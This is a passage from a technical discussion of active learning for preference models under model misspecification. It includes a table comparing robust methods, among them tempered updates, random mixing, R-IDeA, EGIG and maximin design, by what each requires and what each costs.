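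In the A/B test, choosing the design helped very little unless the learner also allowed for a wrong model. In the regression, choosing the design gave most of the benefit, and allowing for a wrong model added only 4%. The best α was 0.115 for the chosen A/B designs and 0.056 for the regression. The researchers could identify these values only because they knew the truth. They treat α as a judgement about how far to trust the model, and leave open how to adjust it as data accumulate.

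Much of the paper is about how hard it is to estimate the score from samples. This is mostly not a problem for comparisons, because the sum over y has only two terms and the learner can estimate both from the posterior samples it already uses for BALD.

### What each method requires

Mixing in random queries is the easiest of these methods to justify, because it doesn't depend on R or on a setting that has to match an unknown error. The last column of the table refers to the tests described above.

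| Method | What the developer must supply | Cost when R is right | Tried on preferences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempered update | The power w | Slower learning, by about ten times at w = 0.1 | In one simulation, with the Gibbs score |
| Bounded loss | The loss and its scale | Some loss of efficiency | No |
| Random mixing | A representative pool and a share | About 10% for a one-fifth share | No |
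| Reweighting | A target distribution and selection probabilities | Possibly more than half the data | No |
| Target-oriented score | Target comparisons | Less knowledge of θ outside the target | Yes, on Chatbot Arena by Du and colleagues |
| R-IDeA | A target sample, λ and τ | None in its own tests, some in a later one | No |
| EGIG | Plausible alternative annotators | Weaker queries if the alternatives are wrong | No |
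| Maximin design | α, or a limit on the error | Slower learning, as with tempering | No |
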